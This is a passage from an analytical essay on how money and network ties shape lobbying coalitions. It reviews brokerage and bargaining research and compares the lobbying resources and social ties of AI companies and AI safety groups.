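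This kind of control is fragile, since few people will keep confiding in a broker who tells each side a different story. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite Roger Gould's research on conflicts between political elites, in which a broker's power grew with the barriers between hostile factions. Gould also observed that a broker who mobilised its own resources could lose its credibility as a neutral party. On this argument, an organisation that spends heavily on a campaign could lose its influence as a go-between.

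After reviewing the evidence, Burt concluded that brokerage contributes more to success than closure does, although the size of the benefit depends on circumstances. His best data came from senior managers and companies, and a manager can win a promotion her colleagues don't get. But members of a lobbying coalition win or lose together, so closure may matter more to them than his data suggest.

Burt also thought that the two mechanisms work best together. New information and opportunities lie in the gaps between groups, but it may take a closed group to use them. In the two-triangle example, C can learn from D which clauses the child-safety groups would support. A and B then have to trust C's account enough to change a proposal they have spent months on.

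### Why the centre is not always the strongest position

In studies of real organisations, it is hard to separate the effect of an organisation's position in a network from the effect of whatever earned it that position. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers assign positions at random. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews four decades of this research, much of which follows a design by Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues (1983). Participants bargain with people they have ties to over how to divide a fixed amount, and a pair that fails to agree in time gets nothing. In most of the experiments, each person can complete only one deal per round.

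Cook, Emerson and colleagues studied a network of five positions and found that the most central position was not the most powerful. A line of five people, P–Q–R–S–T, shows how this can happen. R has the highest betweenness at 0.67, against 0.5 for Q and S. But P can deal only with Q, and T only with S. If each person can make only one deal per round, at least one of P, R and T must go without. Q and S can turn to P and T, who would accept a small share rather than get nothing, so R has to make Q or S a generous offer despite being the most central.

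How much a central position helps a lobbying group depends on what the parties exchange. Neuhofer and colleagues distinguish networks where a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another from those where deals are independent. A group that sends a briefing to one ally can send it to ten more, so a central position should help with information. But a committee may have only one seat for a safety expert, and a senator may agree to champion only one bill. When groups compete for something scarce, their alternatives should matter more than how central they are.

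Weaker players can also gain influence by combining. In 1984 Cook and Gillmore ran a three-person experiment in which the two weaker participants could form a coalition against the stronger one. They often did, especially when the imbalance was severe, and the coalition and the stronger participant then split the profits almost equally. This is good evidence that cooperation can make up for a weak starting position. It also suggests that a large lead gives rivals a reason to unite, which is one way counter-mobilisation could arise.

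Later experiments by Willer, Van Assen and Emanuelson showed that power falls as a network becomes denser. In a dense network almost everyone has another partner to turn to, so close ties should make the members of a lobbying coalition more equal. The experiments do not show that the coalition as a whole becomes stronger against outsiders, since the participants had no legislators to persuade or voters to mobilise.

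### What studies of lobbying groups have found

Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, asked why some members of a coalition do most of the work while others only lend their names. They studied 171 of the most active interest groups in US health policy and 74 coalitions that the groups belonged to. A representative of each coalition picked out its leaders from the membership list, whether or not they held a formal post. The average coalition had about 14 members from the sample and fewer than four leaders, so roughly a quarter of members were leaders.

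The researchers tested two features of coalitions. To measure partisan diversity, they asked 95 congressional staff which groups they dealt with regularly and considered reliable. A group counted as leaning Republican if more Republicans than Democrats rated it this way, and a coalition counted as diverse if its members leaned in different directions. To measure how close the members were, the researchers counted the other coalitions each group shared with its partners and adjusted for the coalition's size.

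Members were more likely to lead when their coalition was more diverse and when they had closer ties within it. A one-point rise in partisan diversity, which ranged from 1.3 to 9.8, increased the odds of leadership by about 30%. That would raise a group's chance of leading from 25% to about 30%. A rise of one standard deviation in closeness would raise the same 25% chance to roughly a third.

The Health Benefits Coalition scored highly on both measures. It united moderate and strongly partisan business associations that had already worked together on many issues, and its representative named eight of its twelve members as leaders. In a coalition against sexually transmitted diseases, only 5% of members led.

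The finding about partisan diversity held in every version of the analysis, but the one about closeness disappeared when Heaney and Leifeld didn't account for how many coalitions each group had joined. Differences in the members' age, type or lobbying budget had no significant effect, so the study supports alliances across party lines but not every kind of diversity. It also relied on one informant per coalition, who may have found it easier to notice each member's work in a mixed coalition. The study did not examine whether active coalitions won or lost.

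In an earlier study, Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz examined influence directly, looking at 115 groups involved in the 2003 law that added prescription drugs to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. They interviewed representatives of 102 of the groups. They expected groups to gain influence by joining more coalitions, by joining larger ones, or by being positioned between other groups in the coalition network. The results supported the last of these expectations. The political scientist Seth Masket interprets this to mean that a group's whole portfolio of coalitions matters more than its work in any one of them.

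Heaney and Lorenz also found that groups have limited control over their betweenness, because it depends on which coalitions other groups join. In the example above, C's score fell by two thirds when B and E started to cooperate.

The causation could also run the other way, since coalitions have good reason to invite groups that are already influential. Heaney and Lorenz thought their results applied mainly to complex legislation. A long AI bill with separate provisions on testing, whistleblowers and children would give a broker many more deals to arrange than a one-page ban on state AI laws.

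Some organisations build ties with their opponents. *The Logic of Brokerage* (Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of about 2,000 interest groups in Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia and Sweden, and found that 42% networked at least once a year with organisations whose interests conflicted with their own. Most of these did so rarely, and fewer than 7% of all groups did so at least monthly.

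Hanegraaff and colleagues argue that groups that can talk to both sides give up some of what they want on one issue to earn a lasting place in policymaking. Officials want workable compromises, so they probably prefer to consult these groups. In Denmark, negotiations that included a major environmental organisation and business associations prepared the way for a tax on farm emissions.

The survey results fit this argument fairly well. Groups that concentrated on direct contact with policymakers and groups that worked on many issues were more likely to network with opponents. Citizen groups were less likely to do this than business groups. The researchers suggest that citizen groups depend more on their public reputation, and ask readers to imagine how Amnesty International's members would react if it worked with an arms manufacturer. But groups whose members had a strong say over policy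 positions were no less likely to talk to opponents, which weakens the idea that members discourage such contact.

Richer groups also networked with opponents more often, so if brokers turn out to be more influential, part of the reason may be their money. The survey data cannot test this because they cover how often groups met their opponents, not whether the groups changed any policy. They also do not show who was connected to whom, which matters because a group that meets its opponents every month has no brokerage power if all its allies meet them too.

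Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) wrote that there was "hardly any evidence" that lobbying coalitions help groups to exert influence, and that most studies had found no effect. Heaney and Lorenz's result is compatible with this, because belonging to a coalition may bring little advantage even if a position between coalitions brings a lot. Both sides of a dispute also often have a coalition, and their efforts may cancel out, as matching budgets do. Studies that measure cooperation and spending on the same issues give a more direct test.

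### How cohesion can fail

Close allies often know the same things. Burt calls two contacts redundant if they have strong ties to each other or lead to the same third parties. In the fully connected coalition of six, each member has five allies to ask about a bill's prospects. If all five attend the same meetings and speak to the same two legislative aides, the fifth answer adds almost nothing to the first. Members may even become more confident each time they hear the same opinion repeated.

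Heaney and Leifeld discuss the possibility that tight groups become "overembedded", relying so heavily on familiar partners that they neglect new relationships and information. Psychologists have long found that members of cohesive groups favour insiders and treat outsiders with hostility, as Hafner-Burton and colleagues note. Combined with the devil shift, this could lead a coalition to mistake a possible ally for an enemy.

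The lobbying studies give some reason to think insularity is avoidable. In the health coalitions, close ties were associated with more leadership, and Heaney and Leifeld found no significant evidence that closeness and partisan diversity undermined each other. In the European survey, the groups that most often formed coalitions with like-minded organisations were also more likely to network with opponents.

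Ties also leave evidence that opponents can use. Hafner-Burton and colleagues observe that telephone and email records can be used to destroy a terrorist network, and that removing a few brokers could seriously disrupt the illegal trade in small arms. Political opponents can lawfully trace shared funders, board members and former employers, then present a dozen organisations as a single interest under different names. A legislator who accepts this description may treat twelve letters of support from these organisations as one.

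A dense coalition can easily survive losing a member, but a disgraced member may do more harm by staying than by leaving. If A is involved in a scandal, journalists can link all five of its partners to the scandal in the fully connected network. In the two-triangle network, they can directly link only B and C, and the child-safety groups can truthfully say they have never worked with A. A coalition can protect itself by recruiting organisations with different donors and supporters, though they will usually have weaker ties to its core.

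## Studies that measure resources and cooperation together

Keeping partners with different donors and supporters working together takes staff time, which costs money, so studies of whether cooperation helps groups win also need to measure what those groups spend. Researchers have rarely measured both well. In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025) reviewed 80 journal articles published between 1985 and 2023 and found that only a handful used network analysis, the main tool for measuring ties between groups.

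The articles also reported conflicting results on whether groups in coalitions had more success or less, partly because they defined "coalition" differently. In 59 of the articles, a coalition means groups that coordinate their work. In 12 it means everyone who wants the same outcome, including groups that have never spoken to each other, and in six it means a formal organisation with members. Estimates of the share of American lobbying organisations that work in coalitions range from 7%, counting only formal coalitions on a particular issue, to 90%, counting any organisation that uses coalitions as a tactic.

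### Cooperation and spending on the same issues

Junk's *Success through cooperation* (2019) comes closest to a direct comparison. She used a survey on 50 policy issues, such as electricity prices, the retirement age and development aid, in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. About a third of the 1,410 interest groups, companies and experts who received the survey completed it. Respondents reported how much they had spent on the issue and how actively they had cooperated with others by exchanging information, coordinating strategy or campaigning jointly. Half had coordinated strategy with someone, and 36% had belonged to a formal coalition on the issue.

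Groups that cooperated more reported more influence, but groups that spent more did not reliably do so overall. The two effects depended on each other. Cooperation helped groups with low or medium spending and made little difference to the biggest spenders, while spending helped groups that cooperated little.

An invented example shows how these findings fit together. Let *C* be cooperation and *R* spending, each on a scale from 0 to 3, and suppose that

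influence = 1 + 0.4*C* + 0.3*R* − 0.1*CR*.

Each step up in cooperation then adds 0.4 for a group that spends nothing, but only 0.1 for one that spends the most. Each step up in spending adds 0.3 for a group that works alone and nothing for one that cooperates as much as possible. In a sample made up mostly of groups that cooperate closely, spending would appear to make no difference, although a group working alone would still gain from it.

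Junk thinks the effect of a group's own money fades because partners effectively share their resources. If so, the study does not show that ties matter more than money, because a measure of each group's own spending leaves out what its richer partners spent. Another weakness is that Junk measured success by perceived influence, and people who spend months in coalition meetings may overestimate what they achieved. Because some answers were missing, only about 330 responses were usable.

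Researchers do not yet know why rich groups join coalitions if they gain so little from them. These groups may want the respectability of poorer partners, or expect help in return on another issue. Most of the relevant studies that Pritoni and colleagues reviewed found that weaker groups relied more on coalitions, but a sizeable minority found the opposite. The reviewers suggest that some groups may be too poor to join a coalition.

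Varone, Ingold and Jourdain (2016), in *Defending the status quo across venues and coalitions*, used public records instead of self-reports. They followed California's policy on embryonic stem cell research through 11 binding decisions between 2002 and 2009: three laws, a ballot initiative, two court rulings and five sets of agency rules. They identified 152 groups that had tried to influence at least one decision and scored each from 0 to 1 by how fully it got what it wanted.

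A group that always defended existing policy scored about 0.52 higher than one that always sought change. Joining more coalitions made no significant difference, and neither did fighting in several places, such as both the courts and the legislature. Business and occupational groups scored only 0.04 higher than the rest, a barely significant advantage.

This is weak evidence against both accounts, because only 13 of the 152 groups joined two or more coalitions, which left few well-connected groups to compare with the others. The large advantage for defenders is also less general than it seems, because the figure mostly compares the winners and losers of a single dispute. The first law permitted the research, so its supporters were defending existing policy in the other ten decisions.

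The measures of money and cooperation overlapped too. Varone and colleagues used a group's type as a stand-in for its wealth, and for the ballot initiative they counted a group as a coalition member if it gave money to a joint campaign. The initiative's supporters raised almost $25 million, 37 times as much as its opponents, and these gifts appear in the data as cooperation. They had a good reason not to use budgets to measure wealth. The initiative set aside $3 billion for stem cell research, so some organisations became richer because their side had won.

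### When a broad coalition helps

An alliance of groups that rarely agree may impress officials more than close cooperation among similar groups. In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Junk tested this on 122 coalitions in the same five countries, again across 50 issues, this time measuring preference attainment. Coalitions that united different kinds of interest, such as companies and charities, did better than uniform ones on issues with many lobbyists, but worse on issues with few.

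Junk offers two reasons. When many groups are watching, policymakers worry more about the political consequences of a decision that lacks wide support, so a mixed alliance reassures them. Strong competition also gives the members of such an alliance a reason to tolerate their differences. On issues that attract few groups, they have to compromise but gain little from it. Attention here means attention from lobbyists, which may differ from the public's. For example, a technical standard can draw many consultation submissions but no newspaper coverage.

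US agencies seem to respond to breadth as well. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with several types of organisation, but showed no such preference for bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Larger and richer coalitions had more influence, so this is one of the few studies in which money and breadth both seem to matter.

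Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. This finding concerns coalitions in general, whereas Junk compared mixed coalitions with uniform ones, which may explain why the results seem opposed. Another possible reason is that agency staff aren't elected, so they may care more about whether a recommendation is sound and less about who will be angry.

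The largest body of evidence on breadth comes from California, where committee staff analyse every bill and list the organisations that sent letters for or against it. A political scientist used more than 250,000 of these analyses, covering 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018, for a 2026 study of groups that represent racial minorities. Such groups usually have little money. The study treats everyone who wrote in on the same side of a bill as a coalition and measures its diversity as

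diversity = 1 − Σ*sᵢ*²,

where *sᵢ* is the share of members that belong to type *i*, such as business or labour. Ten business groups score 0. Eight business groups and two unions score 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, and two groups from each of five types score 0.8.

Each extra supporter, after subtracting opponents, raised the odds that a bill would pass both chambers by 1% to 3%. Going from no diversity to nearly the maximum raised those odds by 20% to 25%. For a bill with an even chance of passing, this would raise the chance to only about 55%, the same gain as from 7 to 20 extra supporters. Coalitions that were both very large and very diverse gained less than the separate figures would suggest. When the model allowed for these combined effects, diversity made little difference to coalitions without a minority group.

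Bills that minority groups supported passed about 66% of the time, roughly the rate for bills with business support. This counts against the idea that poor groups lose because they are poor. But the letters don't include information about the budgets of these groups or their allies, and groups choose which bills to write about.

The California study also roughly measures cohesion by how often the groups on one side had lined up together on earlier bills. Across all bills, coalitions that were large, mixed and included minority groups did worse than expected. Among the quarter of bills whose supporters had the longest shared history, this disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, and diversity predicted success better than size did. The study concludes that large, mixed coalitions work when their members have cooperated before.

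That is plausible, but estimates from a quarter of the sample are much less precise, so a real penalty could easily lose statistical significance. The estimated odds ratio of 0.688 still points to a penalty. Groups can also take the same side for years without coordinating.

Two police reform bills from 2019–2020 illustrate the argument and why it is hard to prove. Police unions opposed both. Steven Bradford's bill had the support of 66 organisations of six types and failed, while Shirley Weber's had the support of more than 200 organisations of eight types and passed. A leading Asian American civil rights group supported both bills. It had previously sided 27 times with the main union behind Weber's bill, but only 13 times with the main union behind Bradford's. This shared history may have helped Weber's bill, but the bill also had three times as many supporters, and legislators may have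 found its text easier to accept.

### Do dense networks get better results?

Most lobbying studies count partners or coalitions, which is a poor measure of how tightly a whole coalition is connected. Research on public services has looked at whole networks. *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (Provan and Milward, 1995) compared the networks of agencies that provided mental health care in four US cities. It judged each network by how patients were doing, as reported by the patients, their families and their case managers. It linked good results to adequate funding, stability, and coordination through a central agency rather than through dense ties among all the agencies.

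In *Networks within networks*, Provan and Sebastian (1998) used data from three cities and found that patients did worse where the full network was more integrated. Patients did better where small cliques of agencies worked closely together, provided that the same agencies both referred patients to each other and coordinated their care.

When a study compares only three or four cities, almost any difference between them could explain the results. *Combining structure, governance, and context* (2015) extended the test to 39 crime prevention networks in the Netherlands. The effective ones were at least three years old, stable and integrated around a centre. They also had either plenty of money or a separate organisation to run the network, and one could make up for the lack of the other. In Junk's survey, cooperation similarly mattered most to groups that spent little.

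These results apply to lobbying only by analogy, because agencies that treat patients have no opponents trying to stop them. The results still suggest that density may be a poor measure of useful cohesion, since organisations that follow one coordinator may act together more easily than those that all consult one another.

### Ties that money can buy

Money can buy some ties. Many American lobbyists used to work for members of Congress, a career path known as the revolving door. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

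The lobbyists knew as much about legislation the day after the senator left as the day before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi similarly found in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) that when legislators moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to move to those committees' subjects too.

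A rich coalition can thus gain a good network position by hiring lobbyists with ties to officials. In a study that counts such ties, these hired connections would look the same as ones a poorer group had built over twenty years, and the researcher would credit the network with something that money had bought. Both studies tracked lobbyists' work rather than policy, so they don't show that the clients got better laws. They also don't show that a coalition can buy trust among its own members, which depends more on how they have treated each other in the past.

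### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Money can also create ties inside a coalition. A foundation that funds ten organisations may pay for a coordinator, invite them to the same conferences and ask them to share plans, so the network gains money and ties at the same time. If the ten then win, a researcher who ignores ties will attribute the win entirely to money. A researcher who compares coalitions with equal budgets may attribute it to the ties, although they would not exist without the foundation.

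Causation can also run in the other direction, since a bill that is likely to pass anyway may attract letters from many kinds of groups. The California bill study describes its results as associations rather than effects.

Selection can work in the opposite direction when groups form coalitions only for their hardest fights. Suppose a lone group wins half of its easy fights and 10% of its hard ones, and cooperation raises the chance of winning a hard fight to 20%. If groups cooperate on all the hard fights and none of the easy ones, coalitions will win 20% of their fights and lone groups 50%. A simple comparison of these rates would make cooperation look harmful, even though it doubled the chance of winning a hard fight.

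*Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) models this kind of selection mathematically. Two groups want somewhat different policies, and each can pay to research whether its proposal would work. If the policymaker has a good alternative, one favourable result will not persuade her, so the groups agree on a common proposal and pool their evidence. If her alternative is weak, one favourable result is enough. Groups that lobby separately then compete for her approval and have to reveal what they find, whereas allies can agree to withhold bad results. In the model, forming a coalition is not necessarily associated with success overall. Where it is, the reason may be that the allies withheld information from the policymaker, whereas the usual explanation is that allies share expertise.

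A coalition's size also affects its density and breadth. If each organisation has time for five close partners, a coalition of *n* members has a density of 5/(*n* − 1). Density is then 1 with six members but only 0.2 with 26, even though each member cooperates just as much. Larger coalitions can also score higher on diversity. On the California measure, the maximum score for a coalition of *n* groups is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. A finding that broad coalitions have an advantage or dense ones a disadvantage may therefore reflect an effect of size, unless the study compares coalitions with similar numbers of members.

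An experiment could separate money from ties. A funder would choose a large number of similar campaigns, for example for the same bill in different states and years, and decide by lottery what each received. Some would get $200,000 to spend as they liked. Others would get help of the same value that could only go on cooperation, such as a shared coordinator and regular meetings. A third set would get both, and a fourth neither. With *M* for the cash and *T* for the help with ties, each equal to 0 or 1,

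chance of success = *a* + *bM* + *cT* + *dMT*.

Comparing *b* with *c* would show which form of help did more for the same cost. A negative *d* would mean that each could substitute for the other, as Junk's results suggest. A positive *d* would mean that money works better in a well-connected coalition. The lottery would remove the bias that arises when likely winners attract partners. The researchers would still need to check that the coordinator had produced closer ties and that the cash had not.

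Such a trial would need roughly 90 campaigns with a given kind of help and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50%. Victories in one state also affect what happens in the next. Kalla and Broockman could randomise requests for meetings because a meeting is quick and there are hundreds of offices to ask, but laws take years to pass and there are far fewer of them.

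Sudden changes that affect only one of the two causes offer an easier test. When a senator retires, lobbyists who used to work for her lose that connection, but their clients keep their budgets. A coalition whose large donor goes bankrupt loses money, though its members still know and trust each other. If coalitions did much worse after losing a connected senator but coped well after losing a donor, that would be good evidence that ties to officials are important. A similar test of cohesion would need an event that broke up a coalition's working relationships without affecting its funding, such as a quarrel between two leaders over something unrelated to the bill.

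Studies would also be stronger if they measured success in more than one way. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) compared how money related to preference attainment, self-assessed influence and reputation among others for 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy. Adding data on who worked with whom before each decision, and on budgets at the same date, would meet most of the objections to the studies above. For AI laws, public records list many of the letters, donations and lobbying contracts, but they seldom record which organisations planned a campaign together.

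## What the AI coalitions have: money, people and ties

Organisations that lobby the US government must report every quarter what they spent and which subjects they raised. They don't have to break down the spending by subject, so Meta's figure covers privacy and child safety as well as AI.

AI companies have rapidly increased their spending on lobbying. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* adds that Apple spent $3.1 million. Tech Oversight, a group that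 campaigns against large technology companies, republishes first-quarter totals for more companies from the non-profit Issue One.

Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many had several clients, so the study also counted pairs of lobbyist and client, and companies and trade associations accounted for 82% of these. The other 18% included unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, so safety groups made up only part of it.

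Nobody seems to publish a lobbying total for the safety coalition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, probably its largest advocacy group, spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and early January 2026, or about $400,000 a quarter, according to the website Legis1.

Philanthropic funding is much larger. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to organisations and researchers preparing for AI that could transform society. The figure comes from *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

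| Resource | AI companies other than Anthropic | Anthropic | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, first quarter of 2026 | Meta $7.1m, Alphabet $4.1m, Microsoft $2.6m, Nvidia $1.3m, OpenAI $1.0m | $1.6m | About $0.4m for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024–25 average) |
| Federal lobbying, third quarter of 2026 | Apple $3.1m, Nvidia $2.15m, OpenAI $1.53m | $2.11m | No total available |
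| Lobbyists, first quarter of 2026 | 307 at six companies, including Anthropic | Part of the 307 | No count available |
| Lobbyist–client pairs on AI, 2025 | 5,016 for all companies and trade associations | Part of the 5,016 | Part of the 1,094 for all other clients |
| Philanthropic grants | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Over $205m from Coefficient Giving, 2024–25 |
| Spending on direct advocacy | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Perhaps $20m a year, a very rough estimate |
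| Staff in US AI governance | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | One advocate for every three researchers, by one estimate |

### How to count the money

Anthropic has its own column because the comparison depends heavily on which side it is counted with. With Anthropic counted as industry, the six companies spent $17.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 44 times what Americans for Responsible Innovation spends in an average quarter. Counting Anthropic in the safety coalition instead lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1. Both ratios overstate the industry's lead on AI, because the largest companies also lobby on many other subjects and the safety coalition includes groups not counted here.

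Anthropic's lobbying doesn't quite fit in either place. Its subjects in the second quarter included AI safety standards, but also export controls and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its third-quarter report covered child safety online and a bill to stop households paying for data centres' electricity.

The same problem affects counts of political donations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms at over $180 million. The total includes Anthropic's money, even though Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding opposite sides of the same contests.

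Totals for "AI lobbying" also include spending by the AI companies' opponents. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, paid more than $1 million of that. An association of songwriters and music publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic or Apple did.

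A later count in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) put these firms' AI income at more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, 36% above the year before. That rise implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet Bloomberg Government had called $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025 a record. The two counts must use different methods, so subtracting one from the other would exaggerate the growth. Oprysko also reports that over 100 organisations had hired AI lobbyists for the first time, though some of them mainly wanted to sell software to the government.

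The safety coalition appears poorly funded if we count only its lobbying, but its grants are large. Coefficient Giving's $205 million is more than five times the roughly $37 million that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026. But AI companies also pay for public relations, policy staff and research that don't appear in lobbying reports. Governments now fund safety research too, and one analysis found that their funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Safety groups could not freely spend any of this money on persuading Congress.

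### Many researchers, few advocates

US tax law is one reason so little philanthropic money reaches lobbyists. Donors can't deduct gifts to organisations whose main work is political advocacy, and many foundations can't give to them at all. Funders also see advocacy as riskier than research, because a clumsy campaign could do more than waste the grant. It could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law.

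The executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had three full-time researchers for every advocate. A colleague thought five to one was more realistic. The colleague also guessed that the world spends about $800 million a year on AI safety and that 2.5% of it, or $20 million, pays for direct advocacy. The colleague allowed for a total between $400 million and $2 billion and a share between 1% and 15%, which puts advocacy spending anywhere from $4 million to $300 million. Both were arguing for more advocacy funding.

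Whether the coalition has too few advocates depends on what is holding it back. The director thought that researchers already knew enough to recommend outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and that what was missing was political effort. He estimated that an average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. The usual replies are that nobody yet knows which policies would help, that the movement has too few people with senior political experience, and that it hasn't yet learned how to campaign well. Those replies are weaker for modest bills than for a full licensing system. Research is also useful for lobbying, since legislators who want to help often need that kind of free expert work, but someone still has to bring it to them.

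The Center for AI Policy, which wanted the government to license the most advanced AI models, had contacts in Congress but no secure income. In two years its small staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides, a total that the six companies' 307 lobbyists could match with fewer than two meetings each. Three offices accepted the center's changes to draft bills. It then ran out of money and closed in 2025.

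Money may not be the whole explanation. The former colleague also blames the group's own mistakes, above all hiring too quickly, which put people in the wrong jobs and left gaps in important skills. The group also lacked a clear direction, and disagreements about how to pursue its mission contributed to two founding members leaving early. Nobody knows how strong a tie a single meeting creates. Still, the case shows that a group can lose its ties when it can no longer pay the people who maintain them. It also shows the weakness of having few possible donors. The group couldn't easily turn elsewhere when a funder said no, much like participants in bargaining experiments who had only one partner.

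### Ties within the safety coalition

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. In their example, a computer science student joins a campus society, chooses a career with the community's guidance and takes a job at an AI company, while still reading safety research on the same forums. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, the community gains contacts in each.

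Much of the community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. In 2022 the movement gained a large donor, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. This was close to a natural experiment in which a coalition loses its money but keeps its relationships. Ahmed and colleagues judged that the community was "still going strong", as one would expect if ties can outlast a donor. But the movement lost less than the bankruptcy suggests, because the funder later renamed Coefficient Giving was still making grants, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which brought AI far more public attention.

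Careers and personal ties also connect safety organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI, has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder used to work at OpenAI. Transformer reports that the founder later became head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, and that he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco area share offices, homes and social circles.

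These ties save time. One researcher choosing people for a new team told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. The ties also risk redundancy, where every contact knows the same things. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, some said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to.

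In 2026, doctoral students at Columbia University mapped a network of 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, using 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They connected two people if they had written a paper together. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. The students took this as a sign of a densely connected community, but a connected network can still have very few ties. A simple chain of 1,815 people has only 1,814 ties, which gives a density of 2/1,815, or about 0.001.

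The method also creates many ties automatically. These papers average at least nine authors, and a nine-author paper adds 36 ties, including ties between people who may never have spoken. The students gave less weight to ties from papers with more authors, so a tie from a ten-author paper counts a third as much as one from a two-author paper. This weighting doesn't change whether the network is in one piece.

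Their more useful finding is that fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60% of the brokers, the quarter of authors with the highest betweenness. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Productivity could explain part of this, because someone who writes many papers has more chances to change employer and to link other authors.

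Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than the leading universities, because their staff mostly wrote with colleagues at the same company. This result depends on the 200 papers the students picked by hand as the field's canon. One critic pointed out that they had probably missed hundreds from fellowship programmes, which pair newcomers with mentors from other institutions.

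### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Allies in AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms, could broaden the safety coalition. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two fields are, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. About 83% of collaborations were within one field.

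The study's best-known result is that the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller concluded that communication between the fields depends on a small elite and would collapse without it.

The researchers' own checks support a weaker conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains, so most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific authors, who would connect almost any two halves of the network. The same applies to the network's fragility, since removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share of chains through the top 1% to zero with both the real and the random labels.

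A different test gives better evidence of a gap between safety and ethics researchers. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random. Even so, about half of the 4,564 authors had worked on subjects from both fields.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also share some concerns. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found overlap on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend starting from these shared problems and leave aside whether the two communities could merge or agree on values. A lobbying coalition could follow this advice by working on a bill that makes developers publish safety information, even if its members disagree about whether AI could cause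 human extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that groups can share meetings and panels for years while talking past each other, so a coalition with many partners may have little cooperation among them.

Co-authorship is poor evidence of lobbying coordination. Two people can write a paper about testing AI models without discussing a bill, and they may want opposite laws. Lobbyists from a union and a safety group can plan a campaign together without co-writing any research. Most organisations that lobby on AI don't write conference papers, so they are absent from both networks.

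### Ties within the industry

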